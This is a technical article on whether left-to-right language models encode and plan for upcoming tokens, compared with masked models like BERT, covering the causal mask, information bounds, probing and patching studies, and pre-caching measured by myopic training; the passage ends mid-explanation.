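# How Left-to-Right Language Models Prepare for Later Tokens, Compared with Masked Models That Can See Them

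## What the causal mask allows and forbids

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Nearly all large ones are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original transformer had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation piece by piece. Each position in the encoder could use information from every other position. Each position in the decoder could use information only from itself and earlier positions. Most later models kept only one of the two halves. BERT (Devlin, Chang et al., 2018) was built from the encoder, and the GPT series from the decoder. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) also classes Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek as decoder-based models.

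In a *causal decoder* such as GPT, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the model learns to predict the next token. In a *masked model* such as BERT, every position can attend to every other, and the model learns to fill in hidden tokens using the context on both sides. The difference matters because the meaning of a word often becomes clear only from the words that follow it. A masked model can attend directly to these later words, called the *right context* of a position. A causal decoder cannot, yet it still produces text whose early words fit the later ones.

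### Tokens, hidden states and attention

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about its position. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. The vector at position *i* after a given layer is the *hidden state* $h_i$. It is also called the residual stream at that position, because each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. The original transformer had six layers in its encoder, six in its decoder, and 512 numbers per position. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per position.

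Each layer has two main parts. A feed-forward network works on every position separately, so it cannot carry anything from one word to another. Attention does the carrying. From each hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position *i* with the key at position *j*, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted values to the state at *i*. In a causal decoder a mask $M$ enters the formula for the weights:

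$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d} + M_{im})}, \qquad M_{ij} = 0 \text{ if } j \le i, \quad M_{ij} = -\infty \text{ if } j > i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Since $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero, a later token gets a weight of exactly zero, however relevant it is. Singh points out that setting the scores of later tokens to zero instead of minus infinity would generally leave those tokens with positive weight.

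Stacking layers does not get round the mask. Before the first layer, the vector at position *i* depends on $x_i$ alone. If the states at positions 1 to *i* depend only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$ after one layer, then the next layer, which combines only those states, gives a result with the same limit. This holds all the way up. For a causal decoder, therefore,

$$h_i = f(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

and for a masked model, in a text of *n* tokens,

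$$h_i = g(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The two training tasks explain why the architectures differ. A causal decoder predicts token *i* + 1 from the state at position *i*, and during training it does so at all positions of a text at once. Without the mask, the model could copy token *i* + 1 from the next position instead of predicting it.

A masked model could also see the tokens it has to predict, so part of its input is hidden. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the token positions at random for prediction. They replaced 80% of these tokens with a placeholder and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They didn't use the placeholder every time because it never appears when the model is later applied to other tasks. The word "mask" has two meanings in this literature. The causal mask blocks attention to later positions, while BERT's masking hides tokens but lets every position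 attend to all the others. Devlin and colleagues describe the smaller BERT and OpenAI's first GPT as nearly identical in architecture apart from the attention pattern.

### "The bank was steep" and "The bank was shut"

In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) use "bank" as a test word because it has one spelling and appears in articles on both banking and rivers.

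In a causal decoder, the state at "bank" is $f(\text{The}, \text{bank})$ in both sentences, so at each layer the two sentences have the same vector there. The same is true at "was". The sentences first differ at the fourth position, where the query at "steep" can match the key at "bank". Attention then brings the value from "bank" to "steep", where higher layers can form the reading "side of a river". Later positions can get that reading by attending to "steep", but the causal mask prevents it from reaching the state at "bank".

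In a masked model, "bank" attends to the later word, so its state can differ from the first layer on depending on whether that word is "steep" or "shut". The model can then represent the riverside meaning at "bank" itself.

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, describe the same effect in sentences that open with "She loves summer" and continue with either a dislike of the heat or praise for warm evenings. They call a causal decoder's states for the shared opening "identical by construction". They work around this by giving the model the text twice, so that each word of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy.

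How much this matters depends on word order. In "the steep bank", the clue comes before "bank", so the decoder can use it. Marques and colleagues therefore warn that when a decoder separates a word's senses poorly, the reason may be that the word came early in its sentence, not that the decoder is less sensitive to context. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a harder case, "the old man the boat". Most readers first take "man" for a noun, then see from the second "the" that it is a verb. A person can reread the sentence, but a causal decoder has to correct the mistake at later positions, while the state it computed for "man" before seeing the second "the" stays the same.

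The last example combines two restrictions that are easy to confuse. A left-to-right model must not use words that do not exist yet, but it can update the state of an old word once newer words exist. Standard decoders freeze that state to save computation, storing the keys and values of past tokens and reusing them at every step. Song and colleagues built a variant, CASTLE, that updates part of the keys of all earlier tokens as the text grows and is still a left-to-right model. Done naively, this updating makes training computation grow with the cube of the text length, rather than the square as in ordinary attention, and much of their paper develops an equivalent method that avoids the cubic growth.

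Removing the causal mask from a trained model without further training does not work either. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning*, using LLaMA, a causal decoder from Meta, on classification tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. With full attention, LLaMA did no better than random guessing. Its weights had been trained only on states computed from the current and earlier tokens.

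### Three meanings of "backward"

Discussions of whether language models "work backward" suffer from the fact that the word covers three quite different things.

The causal mask prevents *backward information flow*, in which a later token influences the hidden state of an earlier position while the model runs. When people say that a decoder "goes back" and reinterprets an earlier word, the new interpretation can only be in the hidden states of later positions.

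*Gradients* do run from later positions to earlier ones, but only in training. A gradient gives, for each weight in the network, the direction of change that would lower the loss, which is the penalty for poor predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make the structure visible by pretending that each position has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. The loss $\ell_j$ at position *j* depends on the copies at positions 1 to *j*, because position *j* can attend to all of these. The total gradient is then

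$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with *j* = *i* train a position to predict its own next token. The terms with *j* > *i* train it to help later predictions. Suppose a training text contains "The bank was steep and muddy", and the model predicts "muddy" badly from the state at "and". The error sends a gradient back through attention to the state at "bank" and to the weights that produced it. The weights change, so when the model next meets "The bank", it computes a slightly different state, still from those two tokens alone. The model can thus learn to compute features at early positions that help at later ones, without the early positions seeing the later tokens. Developing features purely for this purpose is called *pre-caching*. Such features can also arise less directly, because all positions use the same weights and a feature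 that helps at one position tends to appear at others too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

The remaining sense is *reasoning back from a goal word*. A poet who wants a line to end on "shore" chooses the earlier words to fit. If a causal decoder does something comparable, a state computed from the existing text must already represent the goal word and then influence the words in between. The mask allows this because information still flows from left to right, even though the reasoning starts from a later word.

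### The limit on what an early state can hold

How much an early state can hold about the right context has an exact upper bound. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, use it to compare the states before an answer with those behind later tokens. For two discrete quantities *A* and *B* it is

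$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\, \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Write $X_{\le i}$ for the tokens up to position *i* and $X_{>i}$ for the tokens after it. A causal decoder with fixed weights computes $h_i$ from $X_{\le i}$ alone. Anyone who has those tokens and the weights can reproduce $h_i$, so the state cannot contain anything about the later text that the earlier text did not already contain:

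$$I(h_i;\, X_{>i}) \;\le\; I(X_{\le i};\, X_{>i})$$

This result is called the data-processing inequality in information theory. It applies to every substitute for right context, regardless of the model's size or training.

Suppose the only two sentences in the world are "The bank was steep" and "The bank was shut", each with a probability of one half. The ending then carries one bit of information. The prefix "The bank" is the same in both sentences, so the decoder's state at "bank" holds zero bits about the ending, and no training can improve on that. The masked model's state at the same word can hold the full bit. If the sentences are instead "The river bank was steep" and "The savings bank was shut", the prefix determines the ending, so the decoder's state at "bank" can hold the full bit too. In ordinary text, the prefix gives partial information about what follows, and the amount varies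 from word to word.

The bound concerns only information, but computation also matters in a network with a limited number of layers. A later position can attend to all the earlier tokens, so an earlier position that prepares something for it adds no information in this sense. The preparation does save computation, because the later position can start from a finished intermediate result and use its own layers for the next step.

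### Reading a text and writing one

The bound's practical effect depends on where the later text comes from. When a causal decoder reads a text by someone else, that author determines the continuation, and an early state can at best hold a good estimate of it. The difficult case is a document followed by a question, which Song and colleagues also mention. The model computes its states for the document before it sees the question, so it cannot tailor them to that question.

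When the model writes, the later text is its own product. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable next token. The next token is then a function of the prefix, the one after that is a function of the prefix plus a token that the prefix determined, and so on, until the entire continuation is a function of the prefix:

$$X_{>i} = F(X_{\le i})$$

Someone who knows the prefix and the weights has no uncertainty left about the continuation. The upper bound therefore rises to the continuation's full information content, and an early state could in principle hold all of it. But the model reaches the tenth word ahead by running all its layers again for each word in between, whereas the state at position *i* has gone through them only once. To have the tenth word ready at that point, the model would need some shortcut to it. Such a state is mathematically possible, but that is not evidence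 that a trained model has one.

When a model samples, it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, and the continuation becomes $F(X_{\le i}, \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ stands for the random draws. These draws happen after the model has computed the state $h_i$, so $h_i$ can reflect how likely each continuation is but not which one will be drawn. This makes little difference when one word has nearly all of the probability. When the model is writing, an early state can also raise the probability of a particular later word and so help make its own prediction come true, which it can't do when the model is only reading. In a chat, the model does both, since it reads the user's message and then writes the reply.

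An early position can prepare for later tokens in three ways. It can compute features for later positions to use, such as features of both senses of "bank", so that the position of "steep" or "shut" can select the relevant ones. It can predict what is likely to follow. When the model is generating text, the state at that position can also help cause a particular later word. Finding traces of "steep" in the state at "bank" does not show which of these is happening, and the traces may be only a by-product of predicting the next word, "was".

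### Probes, patching, steering and sparse features

Researchers have four main tools for telling these cases apart. Three of them usually treat a feature as a direction in the hidden state. Rofin and colleagues write the feature as the inner product $\langle w, h_i \rangle$ of a fixed vector *w* and the hidden state $h_i$.

A **probe** is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict some property from hidden states. To test for look-ahead, one trains it to predict the token two or three places further on. Success on fresh text shows that the states contain accessible information about that token, but not that the model uses it, a point that Marques and colleagues take from an earlier survey of the field. The model may not even have done much of the work, because a probe given a state that identifies the current word can memorise which words tend to follow. The result must therefore be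 compared with that of a probe trained on a simpler input. Wu and colleagues went further in one experiment by using the sine of ten times an input number as the target. This has practically no linear relation to the input, so a linear probe could not have computed it unaided.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues distrust probes and don't use them. Instead, they compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and count how often codes for earlier and later states occur together. Their method still needs a trained compressor, which discards information, and they treat results as comparable only within one experiment. It also measures association, so, like a probe, it doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

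**Activation patching** can test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on two texts, replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from the other, and checks whether the output shifts toward that of the other run. In the example above, patching "bank" from one sentence into the other changes nothing because the two states are the same vector, so the test is informative only when the prefixes differ. If the output does shift, the patched state has a causal effect in that context, but patching a whole state does not identify which part of it was responsible. If the output does not shift, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the state, because later positions may get the same information from somewhere else.

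Marques and colleagues report a finding by Scott and colleagues (2026) that in three causal decoders, the two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved back together by the last, while the models' predictions continued to diverge. Patching and removing layers supported a causal account of this pattern. It helps to use more than one method, because a researcher who measured only distances in the final layer would have concluded that the models hardly kept the senses apart.

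**Steering** means adding a chosen direction to a hidden state, or changing the strength of a feature, and recording how the output changes. If pushing the state at the end of one line towards "shore" makes the next line end on "shore", that direction can control the later word. This doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction without intervention. Strong pushes can also produce states that never occur in normal operation, so the effect may reflect the intervention more than how the model normally works. The obvious control is to push with the same strength in random directions.

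**Sparse features** come from a learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands,

$$h_i \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

where *b* is a constant vector, $d_k$ are the directions and $a_k$ their strengths. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary for a different task. It takes the input of a feed-forward network and imitates its output, so that researchers can trace which features give rise to which others. Many of the resulting units are active on a recognisable topic, word or grammatical role, and unlike a probe the dictionary does not require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. The labels, however, are people's summaries of the texts on which a unit is active, and the reconstruction always leaves a remainder that may matter. A unit labelled "shore" that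 is active before the word appears is a good candidate for a plan. To count as one, it has to change the later text when researchers suppress it or swap it for another.

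## Reading future tokens from a hidden state

A causal decoder predicts the next token from its hidden state, but that state need not contain any information about the token after that. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does in GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model, and much of the work on this question starts from that experiment.

### Three ways of reading one state

In the paper's example, GPT-J continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead to "New", and the question is whether it already contains "York" too.

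Pal and colleagues first trained linear maps. One kind goes directly from the state at "in" to a score for each of the 50,400 entries in GPT-J's vocabulary. The other kind predicts a second hidden state, the one GPT-J will have at the following position after its last layer:

$$\hat h^{(28)}_{i+1} = f\big(h^{(l)}_i\big)$$

The superscript is the layer, and *f* is the linear map. GPT-J's output layer then turns the predicted state into a word. If the map works, the predicted state resembles the state at "New", and the word is "York". Each layer and each distance, up to four tokens ahead, had its own map.

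A linear map can miss information that GPT-J's higher layers would decode, so Future Lens also patched states between unrelated texts. It ran GPT-J on a neutral prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state at "in" from a text that continues with "New York", and let the higher layers process it. Nothing in the neutral prompt suggests New York, so if GPT-J then predicts it, the information came from the patched state.

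A hand-written prompt may be poorly suited to reading future tokens from a transplanted hidden state. In their last method, Pal and colleagues replaced the prompt's words with ten trainable vectors. They trained these vectors to bring GPT-J's predictions after the transplant as close as possible to its predictions in the original text. They kept GPT-J's weights fixed and learned a separate prompt for each layer.

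The test used 1,000 positions from the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on, and measured how often each method's top token matched GPT-J's own. The learned prompt did best. For the token two places ahead, its match rate passed 48% at some layers and peaked at layer 14. A bigram baseline, which uses only counts of which token follows which, reached 20.1%. At layer 14, the two linear maps matched about a quarter of the time, and the hand-written prompts were near the bigram baseline.

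The 48% comes only from positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The transplant methods also received the tokens between the hidden state and the target. When the learned prompt had to produce "York", GPT-J had already processed "New" after the transplanted state, and "New" alone makes "York" a fair guess. The linear maps did not receive these tokens, and they beat the bigram baseline by only about five percentage points. Their result is the safer estimate of how much a simple method can get from the state alone.

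Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token. The learned prompt correctly predicted the following token in 26% of cases where that confidence was below 30%, 57% where it was between 30% and 60%, 77% where it was between 60% and 90%, and 95% where it was above 90%.

Accuracy was highest at the last layer for the next token, but in the middle of the network for the token after it. One plausible explanation is that the upper layers turn the state into a prediction of the next token and lose other information in the process.

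### How accuracy falls with distance

For names of several tokens, Pal and colleagues' best method scored 44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four tokens ahead. The method received one more true token at every step, so this gentle decline is only weak evidence of how far ahead tokens can be read from a single hidden state.

Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, made a cleaner comparison on Pythia, a family of open models trained only on the next token. They first worked out what a model's own predictions imply about the second token ahead. This takes a sum over every possible next token *y*:

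$$p(x_{i+2}\mid x_{\le i}) = \sum_y p(y\mid x_{\le i})\; p(x_{i+2}\mid x_{\le i},\, y)$$

The sum takes a lot of compute, because the model has to run again for each candidate *y*, so they kept only the candidates that made up 99% of the probability. They then tried to get the same answer in a single pass by freezing the model, copying its last layer and training the copy to predict the second token from the states below it.

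The task was German-to-English translation, and a prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the five most probable. The model used for the first two columns had a little extra training on translation.

| Pythia model | Next token | Second token, by the sum | Second token, by the trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M parameters | 0.827 | 0.682 | 0.500 |
| 1B | 0.847 | 0.730 | 0.590 |
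| 1.4B | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.573 |
| 2.8B | 0.881 | 0.777 | 0.607 |

The drop from the first column to the second reflects uncertainty about the text. Predicting one more step ahead lowers the score by 10 to 15 percentage points, even in translation, where the German sentence largely determines what comes next. The further drop to the last column occurs because one extra layer can't read the answer from the frozen states, even though the model can work it out from the same prefix by running again. Mehra and colleagues found that in the larger models the middle layers already come close to the final next-token prediction, and they think the network has probably discarded the information needed to predict the second token. Training the model together with the new layer helped, with a best result of 0.667 for the largest model, but did not close the gap. The test used only 50 sentences.

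*Your LLM Knows the Future* (Samragh, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports a single example in which an ordinary pretrained model received the question "what is two plus two?" followed by meaningless placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the correct word of the answer was among the model's 200 most probable predictions. After training with special mask tokens, it was among the top ten. The original weights stayed frozen, but small added modules were active at the mask positions, and each mask token passed through all the layers. The improvement therefore shows what a model can compute about later tokens with extra positions and some training, not that the state at the question mark already contained "four".

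The method generates several tokens at once and keeps those that ordinary decoding confirms. It made generation nearly five times faster for code and mathematics, but only about two and a half times faster for general chat. We would expect this difference if look-ahead depends on how predictable the text is.

Measurements over longer distances come mostly from models trained to predict several tokens, which should make them better at this task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports such a model's loss for each of the next 16 tokens, and the loss is clearly higher at each additional step. *L-MTP* (2025) treats this decline as a general property, with the probability of the right token falling at every step. That is reasonable on average, but individual texts can be exceptions. After "what is two plus two?", the word "four" is nearly certain to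 appear, but the words before it could be "the answer is" or "two plus two equals".

In models trained only on the next token, future tokens seem to be readable only a short distance ahead. By comparing compressed states, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the computation before an answer relates mainly to its next few tokens, though it reached further on tasks that required it. On general text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead do no better than guesses based on word frequency.

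### Properties of a whole answer

A hidden state can hold a good deal of information about the kind of text that is coming, even if it holds little about the exact tenth word. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for six properties of the coming response in the states a model computes for a prompt, before it writes anything. The two structural properties are the length of the answer and the number of steps in a mathematical solution. The two content properties are the animal that will appear in a story and the option the model will pick in a multiple-choice question after first explaining its reasons. The last two, whether the answer will be correct and whether the model's verdict on a statement will match the truth, have to be checked against outside facts.

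The experiments used eight open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four of them tuned to follow instructions. Each model answered by greedy decoding, and a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, learned to predict each property of the answer from the prompt's hidden states. The probes beat chance on all six properties. They also kept part of their accuracy on a second dataset for the same task, such as a different collection of mathematics problems for the probe that predicted solution steps. Within a family of models, probe accuracy rose with model size. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probes, and the estimates from models without instruction tuning had almost no correlation with the true length.

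These results don't require the model to have planned its answer. Harder problems take more steps and more often get wrong answers, so a probe that reads only the difficulty of the question will beat chance on both properties. The transfer between datasets does not rule this out, because difficulty affects both in the same way. Since greedy decoding makes the whole answer a function of the prompt, a flexible probe can also learn part of that function by itself. Dong and colleagues point out that small probes, usually with far fewer than 128 hidden units, were enough, and that the properties become readable only after several layers. Both facts count against simple memorising of words, but they fit a model that represents the question's difficulty just as well as one that has planned its answer.

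The researchers also tracked two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, while the model was writing. The probes' accuracy began high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers interpreted this as an early outline, then word-by-word work, then a clearer plan. But they had trained the probes on states at the end of the prompt and applied them unchanged to later positions, so the dip may only mean that the model stores the information differently there. The late rise is to be expected, since by then the model has written more of the answer.

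### The coming paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text of the next paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one method, they copied the states from all layers into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue writing. In the other, they used a linear map to turn the states into a vector, which a separate system, SONAR, decoded into sentences.

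For comparison they let the model write with no information at all, with the first few tokens of the real paragraph, or with the full context. They scored the results by the similarity of text embeddings and by the ratings of another language model:

| What the text was produced from | Similarity to the real paragraph | Related subject or closer | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
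| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | not given |
| First 5 tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | not given | 17% |
| States copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

By this measure, the states at the break are about as informative as five tokens of the paragraph. The linear map mostly recovered the topic, while copying the states failed more often but sometimes recovered details. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that text embeddings may give too much weight to a text's first words, which would favour the baseline that starts with the real first words.

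The subject scores have a simpler explanation than a plan for the paragraph. The prompts in this dataset specified a title and a list of topics, and the state at the break comes after both. The empty prompt had neither. Adding the title to it would have made the comparison fairer and would probably have narrowed the gap between 4% and 76%.

The same doubt applies to their test of which layers matter. They used two prompts, both asking for a paragraph on cleaning a house, followed by one on monster trucks in the first prompt and a kidney disease in the second. They then mixed the states of the two runs at the break between paragraphs. Layers about 60% to 80% of the way up most influenced the second paragraph's topic. The state there affects the later text, but it may be passing on a topic that attention has just fetched from the prompt.

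The timing supports that reading. In Gemma-2-9B, across 20 pairs of topics, text decoded from tokens shortly before the break had a similarity of only 0.12 to the second topic. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Pochinkov and colleagues call the model relatively myopic. Results were weaker still for whole documents. A linear map from the state at the end of the prompt recovered an outline that matched in subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but overlapped in detail even minimally in only 24%.

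### A decodable future without a plan

Pochinkov and colleagues say a model plans at the paragraph scale if information about the coming paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it, whatever the mechanism. Dong and colleagues use much the same criterion. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reject it in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and one of their counterexamples is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

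Suppose such a model works by adding two to the last number. At "6", its state has to represent 6 so that it can produce 8. A researcher trains a probe on this state to predict the number three places ahead. The probe learns to add six, outputs 12, and is always right. A probe trained to predict a hundred places ahead would be right too. Yet nothing in the model represents 12 at this point. The model will produce 12 later by applying the same rule three times.

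An intervention can also mislead. If the researcher replaces the state at "6" with the state from "20", the model continues with 22, 24 and 26. The third number changes from 12 to 26, but only because the first number changed and each later number follows from the one before. Evidence for a plan has to show that a representation of the later token itself affects the output, not just a representation of the next step.

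Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions. A representation of the later word must cause the model to produce that word and to write a context that suits it. Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. The first condition would then hold, but the second very likely fails, because the only word in between is "is", which would be the same for any capital.

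Decoding can thus succeed in at least three situations. In a *fixed phrase*, such as "New York City", the first word nearly determines the rest, and a state that leads to "New" in the right context will carry traces of "York" through association. Names alone don't explain the results of Pal and colleagues, whose accuracy on names was no higher than elsewhere, but ordinary language has many other stock phrases. In *predictable text*, such as a translation or a sum, the prefix determines what comes next, so any good summary of the prefix is also informative about the continuation. With a *held intention*, several continuations would do equally well, but the model has already selected one, and that choice governs what it writes.

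The first two situations can't be used to detect the third, because the later word would be the same with or without an intention. A test needs a case where the text allows more than one later word.

### Swapping the animals

One property that Dong and colleagues studied comes close to this. A model given the first sentence of a children's story and asked to continue with a new animal character could choose a fox, a rabbit or a bird. In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment and added an intervention. They trained probes for the four most common animals on the state at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, one of the original models, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7, similar to those in the first study. (F1 combines the share of cases of a class that a probe finds with how often it is right when it names that class.) In the newer Qwen-3 family, scores were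 near 0.6 for two sizes and below 0.5 for the others.

They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first prompt, they replaced its states at the last token with those of the second, at every layer. If those states held the choice of animal and controlled the story, the second animal should have appeared. In every model, it appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. Llama-3-8B responded more strongly than the Qwen models.

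The result seriously undermines the claim that the probe had found a plan. The patch replaced everything the probe could have read at that position, but the story usually still included the same animal. Later positions can attend directly to the opening sentence, so the model can choose the fox again when it has to name an animal. Hanna and Ameisen also looked at the words before the animal. One continuation introduces "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many animals, so they give no sign that the model had prepared the sentence for a fox in particular.

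The experiment replaced the states of only one token, so it does not rule out a plan held elsewhere, such as a choice spread over several positions. Pochinkov and colleagues also raise the possibility that planning information in their own results is spread across many tokens. The appendix also reports no tests of the other five properties. Answer length, for example, might depend more on the end of the prompt than the choice of an animal does.

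Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Dong and colleagues write that the causal link between the representations and the text is still an open problem, so the appendix contradicts their use of "planning" more than their measurements. Defenders of the broader use can point out that a reliable forecast of an answer's length or correctness is valuable even if the model never uses it, for instance to stop a bad answer early. That is a good reason to build such probes, but it isn't evidence that the early state influences the later words.

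### An estimate in place of the later text

Look-ahead gives a causal decoder a partial substitute for right context, because later positions can attend to a hidden state that already reflects what is likely to come. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a state that encodes "New York City" as the likely continuation contains nearly the same information a masked model would get from reading those words. The confidence figures from GPT-J show that this advantage shrinks quickly as the model becomes less sure of its next word.

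The loss can be measured in bits. If the actual continuation has probability *p* given the prefix, reading it supplies another $-\log_2 p$ bits. A continuation with a probability of 90% supplies about 0.15 bits, so a masked model that reads it gains almost no information beyond a good estimate. One with a probability of 1% supplies 6.6 bits. In "The bank was steep", the words "was steep" are similarly unlikely if everything before them has suggested money, because the decoder's state at "bank" will then favour the wrong sense.

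## Pre-caching and the training test for it

When a causal decoder processes "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving facts about the tower, such as its location, although the next word is very likely "is". *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this finding, from an earlier study, as evidence that models do computation that isn't needed to predict the next token. The location will be useful if the sentence continues "is in". But it could also help predict the next token, because the text might continue "in Paris". We therefore can't infer why an earlier position computed a feature just from a later position's use of it.

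Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why a model computes features that are useful at later positions. Under pre-caching, training develops these features because they help there. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. The look-ahead that Future Lens found in GPT-J is consistent with both. To separate them, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that can reward pre-caching and measured how much worse the models became.

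### Which gradients reward early work

With a separate copy $\theta_i$ of the weights at each position *i*, the training gradient is a sum of terms $\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$, one for each pair of positions. The sum follows from the chain rule: a real transformer has a single set of weights, so a change to it changes all the copies at once, and their effects on the loss add up. For a text with three positions, the terms form a triangle, because the causal mask keeps the weights at later positions from affecting earlier losses:

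| Weights used at | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ |
| Position 2 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$ |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3$ |

Suppose a feature at position 1 doesn't affect the prediction there. Changing it leaves $\ell_1$ the same, so $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1$ doesn't train the model to compute it. If position 3 reads the feature through attention, changing it alters $\ell_3$, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ can strengthen the weights that compute it. The terms above the diagonal, with *i* earlier than *j*, are therefore the only ones that train the model to compute a feature because a later position reads it.

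Without them, the feature could still appear at position 1 through the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe, if the diagonal term for some other position reinforces it.

A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 above the diagonal, but these counts don't measure the terms' strength. Wu and colleagues measured it on the public training checkpoints of Pythia-410M. The diagonal terms together gave a larger gradient than the remaining terms at every stage of training, so the immediate next token dominated the gradient.

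The terms above the diagonal reward a model for preparing in its hidden states, but not for choosing words that make the rest of the text easier to predict. In pretraining, the next input is always the true next token, whatever the model predicted, so a prediction has no effect on later losses. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training consequence-blind and notes that this can stop being true when the training text comes from models. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output is not consequence-blind either, since each token the model chooses becomes part of its later input.

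### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

Wu and colleagues call a model *myopic* if each position serves only its own next-token prediction. For weights that all positions share, the condition is

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

The last argument is the set of weights used at position *i*, and the others are the weights that produced the earlier states. Under this condition, no other weights at position *i* would predict the next token better on average, given those earlier states. Minimising $\ell_i(\theta, \dots, \theta)$ would not work as the condition, because it would also adjust the earlier positions to improve the prediction at position *i*.

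The *myopia gap* is the difference in total loss between the best myopic model and the best model of any kind:

$$\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta) \;-\; \min_{\theta}\, \ell(\theta, \dots, \theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

It cannot be negative, because the myopic models are a subset of all models. It depends on the architecture and the data, and it describes what is achievable without pre-caching. For a particular trained model with weights $\theta^*$, Wu and colleagues define the *local myopia bonus*:

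$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta) \Big)$$

Here the trained model still computes the earlier states, but new weights compute the current position and are trained only for the prediction made there. Any improvement in that prediction shows how much accuracy the trained model gave up to prepare for later tokens.

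Suppose a text has two positions and the first has room for one feature. Feature A would lower the loss at position 1 by 0.1, and feature B would lower the loss at position 2 by 0.5. Ordinary training picks B and myopic training picks A. Compared with the ordinary model, the myopic model's loss is 0.1 lower at position 1 and 0.5 higher at position 2, so the gap is 0.4. The ordinary model's local bonus is 0.1, because new weights at position 1 could use A while position 2 still reads B from the ordinary model. The gap could be small even when both differences are large, because they could nearly cancel, so Wu and colleagues estimated the bonus separately.

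### Cutting the gradient at the keys and values

A position can read earlier ones only through their keys and values, so this is where the gradient has to stop. In myopic training, the program makes a copy $\bar h_j$ of each earlier hidden state that holds the same numbers but passes no gradient back. It computes the keys and values of earlier positions from these copies, while the current position uses its own key and value as usual:

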